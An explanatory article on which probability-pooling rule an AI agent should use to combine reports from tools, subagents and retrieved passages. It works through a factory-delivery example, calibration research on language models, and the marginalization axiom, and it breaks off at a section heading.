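# Which belief-pooling rule should an AI agent use to merge advice from many sources?

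## The reports an agent receives and the rules for merging them

Opinion pooling is the problem of combining several probabilities for the same claim into one. It arises whenever someone has to act on advice from sources that disagree, such as a minister with several epidemiologists or a forecaster with several weather models. Statisticians and philosophers have studied it since at least the 1960s, mostly for panels of human experts. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks and call other software, now face the same problem many times in a single job. For one question, an agent may receive a number from a statistical tool, another from a subagent (another model handling part of the work), and a page of retrieved text with no number in it.

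Suppose an agent handles purchasing for a small factory and must judge whether a delivery of parts will be late. A statistical tool gives a probability of 0.30, and a subagent that has looked into the shipment gives 0.80. The agent needs a single probability to decide whether to book a backup courier.

### Credence, odds and evidence

A credence is the probability that a source or an agent assigns to a claim. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), use the word for opinions that vary in strength and can be represented by numbers. The tool's credence that the delivery will be late is 0.30, so its credence that the delivery will be on time is 0.70.

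The odds of a claim with probability p are p/(1−p). The tool's odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43, and the subagent's are 0.80/0.20, or 4. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives back the probability. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is −0.85 for the tool and 1.39 for the subagent. A probability of one half has log-odds of zero. The same change in probability changes the log-odds more near 0 or 1 than near one half. Moving from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles the odds, as does moving from 0.50 to 0.67.

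Odds are useful because they make Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test that comes up positive ten times as often in people who have it as in people who don't. A positive result raises the odds of disease from 1:999 to 10:999, a probability of about 1%. In log-odds, this adds ln 10, or about 2.3. Independent pieces of evidence therefore add up on the log-odds scale, which is why Neyman treats log-odds as the natural unit for the strength of evidence.

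### Calibration and scores

A source is calibrated if its claims at credence p turn out true a fraction p of the time. If a calibrated tool gives each of 100 deliveries a 0.30 chance of being late, about 30 of them will arrive late. Calibration alone doesn't make a source informative, though. If a fifth of all deliveries are late, a tool that returns 0.20 every time is calibrated, but its reports don't distinguish the deliveries more likely to be late from the rest.

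Scores of forecast accuracy reward both qualities. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the credences and the truth, counting the truth as 1 for what happened and 0 for what did not. Elkin and Pettigrew's illustration is a credence of 0.4 in a claim that proves true, which scores 0.36 for the claim and 0.36 for its negation, 0.72 in all. Lower is better. If the delivery is late, the tool scores 0.98 and the subagent 0.08; if it is on time, they score 0.18 and 1.28. (Some writers keep only one of the two terms for yes/no questions, which halves every figure.)

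The log score is the natural logarithm of the credence a source gave to what happened, and here higher is better. If the delivery is late, the tool scores −1.20 and the subagent −0.22. If it is on time, they score −0.36 and −1.61. The worst possible Brier score is 2, but a source that gave zero credence to what happened gets a log score of minus infinity.

Under both scores, a forecaster does best in expectation by reporting its true credence. Many plausible-looking payment schemes lack this property. Neyman considers paying a forecaster the probability that she gave to the actual outcome. If she thinks the chances of sun, cloud and rain are 70%, 20% and 10%, she earns 0.54 on average by reporting those numbers and 0.70 by reporting that sun is certain. Under the Brier score, by contrast, a subagent whose true credence is 0.80 expects a penalty of 0.32 if it reports 0.80 and 0.40 if it reports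 1.

### The pooling rules

A pooling rule is a function that turns several sources' credences into one. Linear pooling is the weighted average that most people would try first:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

The weights are non-negative and sum to one. With equal weights, the agent's credence in a late delivery is (0.30 + 0.80)/2 = 0.55. The agent can also give more weight to the sources it trusts more. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine three epidemiologists whose credences that polio will be gone by 2030 are 0.20, 0.60 and 0.70. Equal weights give 0.50. If the third scientist's research is not on polio, weights of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5 might be fairer, and they give 0.46.

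Geometric pooling, also called logarithmic pooling, multiplies where linear pooling adds. It takes a weighted geometric mean of the credences in the claim, does the same for its negation, and rescales the two results so that they sum to one:

p = p₁^w₁ · p₂^w₂ / [p₁^w₁ · p₂^w₂ + (1−p₁)^w₁ · (1−p₂)^w₂]

With equal weights, each exponent is 1/2. The square root of 0.30 × 0.80 is 0.490 and the square root of 0.70 × 0.20 is 0.374, so the pooled credence is 0.490/(0.490 + 0.374), or 0.57. Averaging the log-odds is quicker. The mean of −0.85 and 1.39 is 0.27, which converts back to a credence of 0.57.

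Multiplicative pooling leaves out the roots:

p = p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1−p₁)(1−p₂)]

This gives 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or 0.63. For a yes/no question, the rule is equivalent to multiplying the odds (0.43 × 4 = 1.71) or adding the log-odds. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, call it "upco", short for updating on the credences of others.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) uses the same pair of reports, 0.3 and 0.8, and places the geometric and multiplicative pools in one family. Both take a weighted sum of the reports' log-odds, with coefficients of one half in the geometric pool and one in the multiplicative pool. Extremizing lies between them. It multiplies the log-odds of a pooled probability by a factor above one, which moves the probability away from one half. A factor of 1.5 takes the geometric pool from 0.57 to 0.60. With two sources, a factor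 of 2 gives exactly the multiplicative pool.

On the delivery the results lie fairly close together. Other pairs of reports pull them apart:

| Reports | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.50 and 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 and 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

Multiplicative pooling treats agreement as corroboration, so two reports of 0.80 produce 0.94. It also treats a report of 0.50 as no information and leaves the other source's number unchanged, whereas both kinds of averaging pull the result toward 0.50. The bottom row shows how much a near-zero report matters under the geometric and multiplicative rules, which both multiply the reports. A report of exactly zero makes the result zero under either rule, unless the other source reports exactly one. Then both formulas give 0/0, and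 a programmer has to exclude such reports or choose a convention. Which rule is right depends on how the sources arrived at their numbers.

Even the small differences in the top row can change what the agent does. Suppose a backup courier costs 60 and a late delivery costs 100, so booking the courier pays once the agent's credence in lateness passes 0.60. Multiplicative pooling leads the agent to book, and the other two rules don't. If the threshold were one half, all three would lead to the same action. Tammet and colleagues warn that a test of pooling rules can miss large differences between the probabilities if it only checks whether the pooled number falls on the correct side of one half.

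Many questions have more than two answers. The linear rule then averages the credences for each option separately. The geometric and multiplicative rules multiply within each option and then rescale across all of them. For n sources and an option k:

- Linear: P(k) = w₁P₁(k) + … + wₙPₙ(k)
- Geometric: P(k) = c · P₁(k)^w₁ · … · Pₙ(k)^wₙ
- Multiplicative: P(k) = c · P₁(k) · … · Pₙ(k)

Here c is the constant that makes the pooled credences sum to one. In an example of Neyman's, one forecaster gives sun, cloud and rain 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. The equal-weight geometric pool is 75%, 15% and 10%. Linear pooling of the same forecasts gives 67.5%, 20.5% and 12%, and multiplicative pooling gives sun nearly 95%. Because of c, the geometric and multiplicative results for sun, unlike the linear one, depend on how the forecasters divided the remaining probability between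 cloud and rain.

In supra-Bayesian pooling, the agent treats the reports as data instead of combining them with a fixed formula. It starts with its own prior probability that the delivery will be late. If the tool returns 0.30 and the subagent reports 0.80, the agent updates its prior by Bayes' theorem, using how probable that pair of reports would be if the delivery were late and if it were not. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, call this approach very natural from a radically Bayesian perspective, but they doubt that anyone has a practical way to obtain such a rich probability model.

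### What tools, subagents and documents supply

All of these formulas take credences as inputs, and an agent's sources differ a good deal in how close they come to supplying one.

A statistical tool comes closest, because its developers can compare its outputs with thousands of known outcomes and correct them before the agent sees a number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the standard correction for probability-based signals as rescaling, in which developers fit a small adjustment on labelled examples held out from training. If a tool has been rescaled and is used on the kind of case it was fitted to, the agent may be able to take its number at face value.

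A subagent's 0.80 is harder to interpret, because a language model's confidence can be obtained in several ways. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares four of them. The 0.80 might be the probability the model assigned to "late" as its next word. It might mean that eight out of ten runs ended in the answer "late". The model might have written "80%", or it might have written "very good chance", which a lookup table then converted to 0.80. For this last method, one of the prompts in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) has the model choose among thirteen phrases, from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain".

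The choice of signal often depends on practical limits. Output probabilities are available only if the model's provider exposes them, and repeated sampling multiplies the cost of every question, while a stated score adds almost nothing. Researchers have not agreed on which signal is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons that favoured different signals: stated scores, output probabilities (on less common questions) and agreement among samples. It then shows that the best signal can change with the method of comparison, even when the answers stay the same.

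A source's stated confidence can be far from how often it is right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct answers. Across four models, the error was 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for a calibrated measure. Such an error matters more to the factory's agent than its choice of rule. Suppose that, in the agent's logs, claims this subagent reports at 0.80 are true only 65% of the time. Replacing 0.80 with 0.65 changes the three pooled results from 0.55, 0.57 and 0.63 to 0.475, 0.47 and 0.44, so all three rules now make an on-time delivery more likely than a late one. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) treats a raw stated score as one noisy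 observation rather than as calibrated truth.

A document usually states no credence in the claim. A carrier's notice that a depot will close on Thursday is evidence about whether a delivery will be late, but the agent has to get a number from it. The agent can ask a language model to read the notice and state a probability, which gives it another subagent's report, with all the problems just described. Or the agent can estimate a likelihood ratio. If such notices precede 30% of late deliveries and 10% of punctual ones, the ratio is 3, which raises a credence of 0.30 that the delivery will be late to 0.56. This update is sound only if the 0.30 did not already take the closure into account. Documents that do print a figure need the same care, because a figure such as "four in five shipments through this port were late last winter" describes a class of shipments rather than this one.

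### Judging a rule by axioms or by accuracy

The formulas are much older than the agents that now use them. Dietrich and List trace linear pooling to Stone in 1961, "or even Laplace". Stone considered a group that had to make a joint decision and agreed on the value of the possible results but not on their probabilities. By 1986, when Genest and Zidek reviewed the subject in *Combining Probability Distributions*, there were enough competing solutions to need a taxonomy and an annotated bibliography.

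There are infinitely many possible pooling rules, so much of this literature uses the axiomatic method, in which theorists state general requirements, called axioms, and work out which rules satisfy them. Dietrich and List note that the axioms may single out one rule or family of rules. If several remain, the theorist can add another axiom, and if none remain, at least one axiom has to go. One simple axiom, unanimity preservation, requires that when all sources hold the same opinion, the pooled opinion is the same too. Linear and geometric pooling satisfy it, but multiplicative pooling doesn't, since it turns two reports of 0.80 into 0.94. This doesn't necessarily count against multiplicative pooling. Dietrich and List argue that the axiom loses its appeal when the sources hold different private evidence. The axioms that matter most to an agent concern what happens when it revises its list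 of options, learns something new or handles unrelated questions together.

The other way to judge a rule is to score its results against what happened. If the delivery is late, the linear, geometric and multiplicative pools get Brier scores of 0.41, 0.38 and 0.27; if it is on time, they get 0.61, 0.64 and 0.80. The order reverses depending on the outcome, so ranking the rules requires a long record of deliveries.

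Some facts about accuracy hold without any track record. Elkin and Pettigrew present a theorem by which the squared error of a plain average equals the average squared error of the sources minus the spread of their reports around that average. In the delivery case the spread is 0.125, so the linear pool beats the sources' average Brier score by 0.125 whether or not the parts arrive late. The multiplicative pool has no such guarantee. If the parts arrive on time, it scores 0.80, which is worse than the sources' average of 0.73. The theorem shows only that averaging beats picking a source at random, and some other rule might do better still.

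Axioms apply to every possible set of reports and require no data. Tammet and colleagues object that axioms can't establish which rule fits the process behind a particular set of reports, or how much accuracy an agent would lose by using the wrong one. Accuracy tests address both points, but only for sources like the ones in the test. An agent with years of logged deliveries can score the rules against one another. If an agent started its subagent a minute ago, it has no such record and has to reason from what it knows about how the subagent produced the 0.80.

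## Finding out what each number means and how the sources are related

The purchasing agent has 0.30 from its tool and 0.80 from its subagent. Before it picks a formula, it needs to know what each number is a probability of and how much evidence the two sources share. Depending on the answers, the right credence in a late delivery could be 0.45, 0.63 or 0.87.

Tammet and colleagues work through this step using ten simple "worlds", each of which specifies how two sources arrive at their numbers and what determines the outcome. This is enough information to derive the correct probability of the outcome from any pair of reports. They call a rule exact in a world if it always returns that probability. They then simulate the worlds, typically for 100,000 rounds or more, to check the derivations and measure how much worse the wrong rule performs.

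### One of two cases, or two pieces of evidence

In the first world, a question has two equally likely readings. For example, a question about Cambridge may concern the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. The claim has a probability of 0.30 on one reading and 0.80 on the other, so its overall probability is 0.55. Linear pooling is exact here, with each reading weighted by the probability that it is the intended one.

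The same thing can happen at the factory if the order number matches two shipments in the carrier's records, and the tool looked at one while the subagent looked at the other. If there is a 70% chance that the factory's parts are in the shipment the tool looked at, the agent's credence should be 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.80, or 0.45. The sources don't disagree, since each number may be right for its own shipment.

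In the second world, both sources report on the same case from separate evidence. One model receives an image and the other receives the accompanying text. Both start from a prior of one half and are calibrated, and their observations are independent given the truth. Multiplicative pooling is then exact, so reports of 0.30 and 0.80 give 0.63.

If the shared prior π is not one half, each report already contains it, and multiplying the odds counts it twice. The agent has to divide it out once:

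combined odds = odds₁ × odds₂ × (1−π)/π

Suppose a fifth of all deliveries are late and both sources started from that base rate. The combined odds are 0.43 × 4 × 4, or about 6.9, which is a credence of 0.87. It may seem odd that the result is higher than either report. But both reports are above 0.20, so both sources have found some evidence of lateness, even the tool that says 0.30. (Tammet and colleagues write that the uncorrected product is too high when the prior is 0.3. Their own formula implies that it is too low.)

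If two subagents read the same notice from the carrier and both report 0.80, the second report adds nothing, so the right credence is still 0.80. Multiplicative pooling would give 0.94. Geometric and linear pooling both give 0.80 when the two reports are identical, so this case doesn't help an agent choose between these two kinds of averaging.

Geometric pooling is also exact, for a different reason, when two sources with independent evidence both double their log-odds. Suppose each source's evidence justifies odds of 4:1, starting from a prior of one half, but each reports 16:1. Together the evidence supports odds of 16:1, and averaging the reported log-odds gives the same result. If every source with independent evidence exaggerates its log-odds by a factor k, the agent should multiply each report's log-odds by 1/k before adding them. Sources with different distortions need different coefficients.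 When one simulated source doubled its log-odds and the other halved them, coefficients of 1/2 and 2 were exact, and no single coefficient for both came close.

Partly shared evidence is harder to pool. Suppose two subagents read the same notice, which makes lateness four times as likely relative to punctuality, and each also finds a private clue that makes punctuality three times as likely relative to lateness. Starting from even odds, each reports odds of 4/3, or a probability of 0.57. All the evidence together gives odds of 4 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 4/9, or a probability of 0.31. Both reports are above one half, so no average of them or product of their odds can give the correct answer. The agent would have to know which evidence the subagents shared. In Tammet and colleagues' simulation of half-shared evidence, even the best single coefficient left a loss that none of their fully shared or fully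 independent cases had.

### Asking whether at least one thing happens

Sometimes the two numbers are probabilities of different events. Suppose the factory needs two consignments, and the production line will stop if either is late. The tool gives the first a 0.30 chance of being late, and the subagent gives the second a 0.80 chance. None of the pooling rules gives the probability that the line will stop, because that depends on a combination of events.

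If the delays are independent, the line keeps running only when both consignments are on time, so the probability of a stoppage is 1 − 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.86. If everything that delays the first consignment also delays the second, the probability is the larger number, 0.80. Without knowing how the delays are related, we can conclude only that the probability is between 0.80 and 1. Linear, geometric and multiplicative pooling give 0.55, 0.57 and 0.63, which are all impossible because they are below 0.80.

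Tammet and colleagues give the example of a system that writes two candidate programs and needs at least one to pass its tests. Similarly, an agent with two chains of reasoning for one conclusion needs at least one to be sound. Suppose both chains rely on the same code check, which is sound with probability 0.9, and each also has a private step that is sound with probability 0.8. Each chain then holds with probability 0.72. Treating the chains as independent gives a 0.92 chance that at least one holds, but the correct figure is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2), or 0.86, because both chains fail if the code check does. With three or more chains, the agent needs to keep a list of the shared steps. In one simulated case, combining the chains two at a time gave 0.832, when the right answer was 0.898. These figures are the probability that at least one argument for the conclusion is sound. The conclusion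 could still be true if every argument for it fails.

The way to combine evidence for and against a claim also depends on how the sources are related when the numbers are strengths (the chance that a source has found something) rather than credences. Suppose the supporting strength is 0.8 and the opposing strength is 0.3. If two searches run independently, the chance of finding support and no opposition is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If each opposing item cancels one particular supporting item, the chance that some support remains is 0.71. If the sources contradict each other and cannot both have decisive evidence, and the agent splits the undecided cases evenly, it gives the claim a probability of 0.83.

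### What the wrong rule costs

To compare the rules, Tammet and colleagues use the log score, which they express as the result of a betting game. In each round, a bettor splits all of its wealth between "yes" and "no" in proportion to the pooled probability, at even odds. One bit is a doubling of wealth. The loss from a rule is how many bits per round its user falls behind a bettor who knows the correct probability. For the main worlds, the losses are:

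| How the reports arise | Exact rule | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative | Independent-events formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two readings applies | Linear | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 | 0.310 |
| Independent evidence, prior of one half | Multiplicative | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 | 0.276 |
| Independent evidence, doubled log-odds | Geometric | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 | 0.381 |
| At least one of two independent events | Independent-events formula | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.269 | 0 |
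| At least one of two nested events | Larger report | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.118 | 0.087 |

A loss of 0.089 bits per round compounds. After ten rounds, the bettor who averages independent evidence has 54% as much wealth as the one who knows the correct probability, and after 100 rounds, 1/478 as much.

Averaging when one should multiply reduces the gain by 0.089 bits per round, about the same as multiplying when one should average (0.085). With independent evidence, the best possible gain is 0.415 bits per round, and a bettor who averages still gains 0.326. But with alternative readings, the best possible gain is only 0.060, and a bettor who multiplies loses 0.025 per round, which is worse than ignoring both sources and saying one half every time.

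Geometric pooling never loses more than 0.070 in the first three rows, but its apparent safety as a compromise depends on the reports that the simulation used. For alternative readings, the simulation used only pairs of moderate probabilities, none below 0.15. If the two readings had probabilities of 0.02 and 0.80, the correct credence would be 0.41 and the geometric pool would be 0.22, a loss of about 0.13 bits rather than 0.002.

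Tammet and colleagues also prove that, for two equally weighted reports p₁ and p₂, linear, geometric and multiplicative pooling always give results on the same side of one half, so a test at that threshold can't detect differences among the three rules. The linear pool exceeds one half when p₁ + p₂ > 1. The multiplicative pool exceeds one half when p₁p₂ > (1−p₁)(1−p₂). The right-hand side expands to 1 − p₁ − p₂ + p₁p₂, and cancelling p₁p₂ leaves p₁ + p₂ > 1 again. The condition for the geometric pool is the same inequality with a square root on each side, which doesn't affect when it holds.

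The result doesn't extend to linear pooling of three or more reports. With 0.99, 0.30 and 0.20, the linear pool is just under one half and the geometric pool is 0.69. Even with two reports, the rules can lead to different decisions at other thresholds, as they did for the backup courier. In one simulation, a system can pay for human review of an answer that may be faulty, and review costs a fifth of the loss from releasing a fault. Averaging independent evidence raised the avoidable cost per answer from 0.165 to 0.182 of that loss.

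Nearly all the analysis covers only two sources and yes/no questions, and the simulations assume that the mechanism and its parameters are known. The results show how serious a mistake would be, but an agent still has to work out which row of the table describes its situation.

### Shared and private information

Dietrich and List reach a related criterion by asking which axioms suit which kind of information. If all sources have the same information but interpret it differently, they recommend geometric pooling. If each source has private information and the sources share only some background knowledge, they recommend multiplicative pooling with a correction for the shared prior. For two sources, this correction is the same as the one above. They think linear pooling can be justified only on procedural grounds, as a fair representation of the people whose opinions are pooled.

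Their argument depends largely on unanimity preservation, which they accept for shared information but not for private information. If every member of a climate panel gives a claim 0.9 after reading the same reports, the panel has no reason to give it any other number. But if each member started from a much lower prior and moved to 0.9 because of private evidence, the panel has more evidence than any one member, and its credence should be above 0.9.

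This verdict on linear pooling is consistent with the first row of the table, where linear pooling is exact, because the two cases have different inputs. Dietrich and List's sources all state their credences in the same events, given what they know. In the Cambridge case, each number is conditional on a different reading, and the agent is averaging over its own uncertainty about which number applies. That gives the agent an epistemic reason to use linear pooling there. The procedural reason is much weaker for the agent, since a statistical tool has no claim to fair representation.

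Dietrich and List acknowledge that many cases fall between the two they analyze. If some of the sources share information that others lack, they say that neither geometric nor multiplicative pooling is justified and that a more complicated rule is needed. The argument for multiplying also fails if the sources' private information is correlated. Most of an agent's sources probably fall into these intermediate cases.

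### Putting the questions to tools and subagents

A tool's documentation may explain what its number means, but the details are easy to miss. For example, "late" might mean a day after the promised date, while the factory needs the parts by noon. The agent also needs to know the base rate built into the tool so that it can correct for a shared prior. Finally, it needs a list of the tool's inputs. If the tool and the subagent both use the carrier's status feed, their reports overlap.

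With a subagent, even the meaning of the number can be unclear. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five language models 300 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on future events. The prompt asked for a yes/no answer and a number from 0 to 100 for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50 only once and averaged 80.1, although only 40% of the events happened. If those numbers were probabilities of "yes", the model should have answered "yes" to nearly every question and been right about 40% of the time. Its answers were right 65.3% of the time, so it must often have answered "no" and given its confidence in that answer.

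On this reading, GPT-5.2 was overconfident by about 15 percentage points, which is bad but much better than the published calibration error of 0.395. The same mistake would cause a large error at the factory. If the subagent concluded that the parts would arrive on time and gave "80%" as its confidence in that conclusion, its credence in a late delivery is 0.20. The linear pool with the tool is then 0.25 instead of 0.55.

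A simple check is to ask separately for the probability that the delivery will be late and the probability that it will be on time. If the sum is far from 1, that is a warning, though it may only mean that the model is inconsistent. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of check on a forecasting system built on GPT-5.1 with access to news search. The mean squared error for claims and their negations was 0.047, which corresponds to sums that differ from 1 by roughly 0.2.

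The agent's developer can also create overlap by accident. The forecasting agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) receives the current market price in its prompt whenever a question comes from a prediction market. This improves its forecasts substantially, but anyone who multiplied the forecast's odds by the market's odds would count the price twice. Similarly, if the purchasing agent passes the tool's 0.30 to the subagent along with the task, and the subagent makes good use of it, the subagent's 0.80 already reflects the tool's evidence and the purchasing agent should act on 0.80 alone. The purchasing agent can avoid this overlap by withholding the tool's number and asking each subagent to list the documents it used. Even then, subagents that run on the same model may make the same errors.

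### Retrieved passages

Documents have a pooling rule in their history. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced a method in which a language model looks up text before it answers. For each question, a retriever picked the best 5 or 10 passages from 21 million chunks of Wikipedia and gave each a probability based on how well it matched the question. In the simpler of their two versions, the model worked out the probability of an answer separately for each passage, and the system added up the results:

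P(answer) = sum over passages of P(passage) × P(answer given the passage)

This is linear pooling, with the retriever's probabilities as weights. If three passages have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the probabilities of a late delivery based on them are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, the pooled probability is 0.61.

As Tammet and colleagues point out, the calculation is right if each weight is the probability that the passage is the relevant one and each answer probability is conditional on that passage. This is the same as the Cambridge case, with passages in place of readings. Lewis and colleagues had some basis for treating the weights this way, because they trained the retriever's question encoder and the answering model together to make correct answers probable. An off-the-shelf search engine's similarity scores don't come from such training. Treating the weights as probabilities of this kind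 also fails when several passages are relevant at once. A notice of a depot closure and a report of a customs strike are two separate reasons to expect a delay, so averaging over them would understate the risk.

Later systems commonly put all the passages into one prompt instead of computing an average. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested four small open models this way, with three passages per question, and had each model state one confidence for its answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was above 0.4 for every model. In more controlled tests on two of the models, adding passages that contradicted the correct one barely changed the stated confidence, and adding irrelevant passages raised it. A weighted average over contradictory passages would normally have moved toward the middle. An agent that gets a single number from such a system should not assume that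 the model has weighed the passages against each other.

### How well calibrated stated probabilities are

All the exact rules for independent evidence assume that reports are calibrated or distorted in a known way. Language models vary a great deal in how well calibrated their stated probabilities are. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. It used the halved version of the Brier score, on which a model that guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence gets 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) score, 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, and its confidence was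 either near 25% or above 80% on nearly all its answers.

Confidence reports from small, cheap subagents need particular care. *ConfidenceBench* found that the larger model in a family consistently scored better than the smaller one. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right. A report of 0.99 from such a model is therefore very weak evidence, but under multiplicative pooling it would outweigh almost every other source.

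Evidence on how well calibrated models are at forecasting is mixed. Nel found calibration errors from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2, although some of that range may come from models that misread the instruction. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that all the selected models were better calibrated than the market, which had an error of 0.069 on 1,367 Kalshi events. The two studies used different questions (three quarters of the second set were about sports), and a model's calibration on one set of questions may be a poor guide to its calibration on another.

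A model's forecasts may also add little to the base rate. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gave models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket with no other information. For four Claude models, the halved Brier scores on events after their training data ended were 0.183 to 0.192. Always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored 0.216. Access to evidence seems to matter far more than the model version. On 64 markets, the system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) scored 0.100 with news search and 0.361 without it, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%.

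Most of these models date from 2025 or early 2026, so a developer would need to test the model the agent uses and the specific signal it will read. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model can have well-calibrated output probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. Some evidence suggests that models contain better estimates than the ones they state. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity that was almost unrelated to the direction that encodes stated confidence. Adjusting the stated number to match this signal reduced calibration error, but the method requires access to the model's internals, which an agent calling a commercial model doesn't have.

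### Correcting the numbers

Platt scaling, a common way to rescale a source's reports, multiplies their log-odds by a factor fitted to the agent's logs and sometimes adds a constant. If the subagent's claims at 0.80 come true 65% of the time, as in the earlier example, the factor is the ratio of the two log-odds, 0.62/1.39, or about 0.45. If the same distortion applies across the scale, a report of 0.95 from this subagent should count as 0.79. The logs need to be reasonably long, since with 40 such claims the observed 65% has a standard error of 7.5 points, which is just about enough to distinguish it from 80%.

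There is only weak evidence for borrowing a factor from someone else's system when a developer has no logs. *AIA Forecaster* reports that its forecasts were too close to one half. Multiplying the log-odds of the averaged forecast by √3, a value from earlier theoretical work that turns 0.80 into 0.92, improved the halved Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Fitting the factor to the same set of questions did slightly better, at 0.1071, and fitting it to a different set did worse, at 0.1104. When Yuan and colleagues tried Platt scaling on their GPT-5.1 system, the score got 1.7% worse. Murphy found no clear overall gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro and small gains for Kimi K2.5. A factor above one helps when a source's forecasts are too close to one half and hurts when they are already overconfident, and a developer can't tell which is true of a new subagent without checking some outcomes.

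Other corrections also use the reasoning or evidence behind a number. Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to read a forecaster's reasoning on a group of logically related questions and revise all the forecasts together. This improved the score by 9.3%, compared with 6.6% for averaging ten runs of the original system. Most of the gain disappeared when they removed the reasoning and left only the numbers. Liu and colleagues used about 2,000 training examples to teach small open models to judge retrieved passages before stating a confidence, which reduced calibration error by 8 to 11%.

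Correcting each source before pooling is usually better. A single factor applied to the pool, like the √3 above, has to correct for both distorted reports and overlapping evidence. If the agent later replaces its subagent or adds a second tool, that factor may no longer fit, and the agent can't tell which of the two corrections is wrong. When each source has its own correction, the coefficients in the pool only have to reflect how much evidence the sources share.

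## Averaging probabilities: stability when options are split or merged

Once the purchasing agent has corrected its sources' numbers, it can choose a rule for combining them. With some rules, the result depends on how the agent lists the possible outcomes. Suppose the agent asks two sources whether the next delivery will be late and, if so, why. For simplicity, suppose also that a late delivery has exactly one of two causes, a customs hold or a depot closure. The first source gives a customs hold a probability of 0.4, a depot closure 0.1 and an on-time delivery 0.5. The second gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The sources disagree about the cause, but both put the probability of a late delivery at 0.5.

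The agent can pool all three options and then add up the two causes, or it can merge the causes into "late" and then pool:

| Rule | Customs hold | Depot closure | On time | Late, pooling first | Late, merging first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Geometric | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Multiplicative | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

For the geometric pool, each cause gets the square root of 0.4 × 0.1, which is 0.2, and an on-time delivery gets 0.5. These add up to 0.9, so rescaling gives 0.22 for each cause and 0.56 for an on-time delivery. This can change the agent's decision even though the sources' opinions stay the same. If a backup courier costs 45 and a late delivery costs 100, an agent that uses geometric pooling will book the courier if it asks only about lateness, but not if it also asks about causes.

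### What stability requires

A pooling rule satisfies marginalization if merging options before pooling gives the same result as merging them afterward. Linear pooling satisfies it because a weighted average of sums is the sum of the weighted averages. Geometric and multiplicative pooling don't, as the last two columns of the table show.

A related requirement, eventwise independence, is that the pooled probability of an event depend only on the sources' probabilities for that event. An event can be a single option or a group of them, so "late" is an event made up of two options. Dietrich and List credit McConway (1981) with a proof that eventwise independence is equivalent to marginalization. Eventwise independence implies marginalization because, if the pooled probability of lateness depends only on the reports about lateness, splitting lateness by cause can't change it. For the other direction,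 suppose the agent merges everything except a customs hold into "anything else". The pooled probabilities for this shorter list can depend only on the reports about a customs hold, because each source's probability for "anything else" is one minus its probability for a customs hold. By marginalization, the pooled probability of a customs hold must be the same for the full list.

Dietrich and List give two pragmatic arguments for eventwise independence. It lets a group deal with a complicated problem one event at a time. It also stops anyone from changing the pooled probability of snow by adding hail to the list of options, which matters if someone other than the agent can influence that list.

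### Why only linear pooling qualifies

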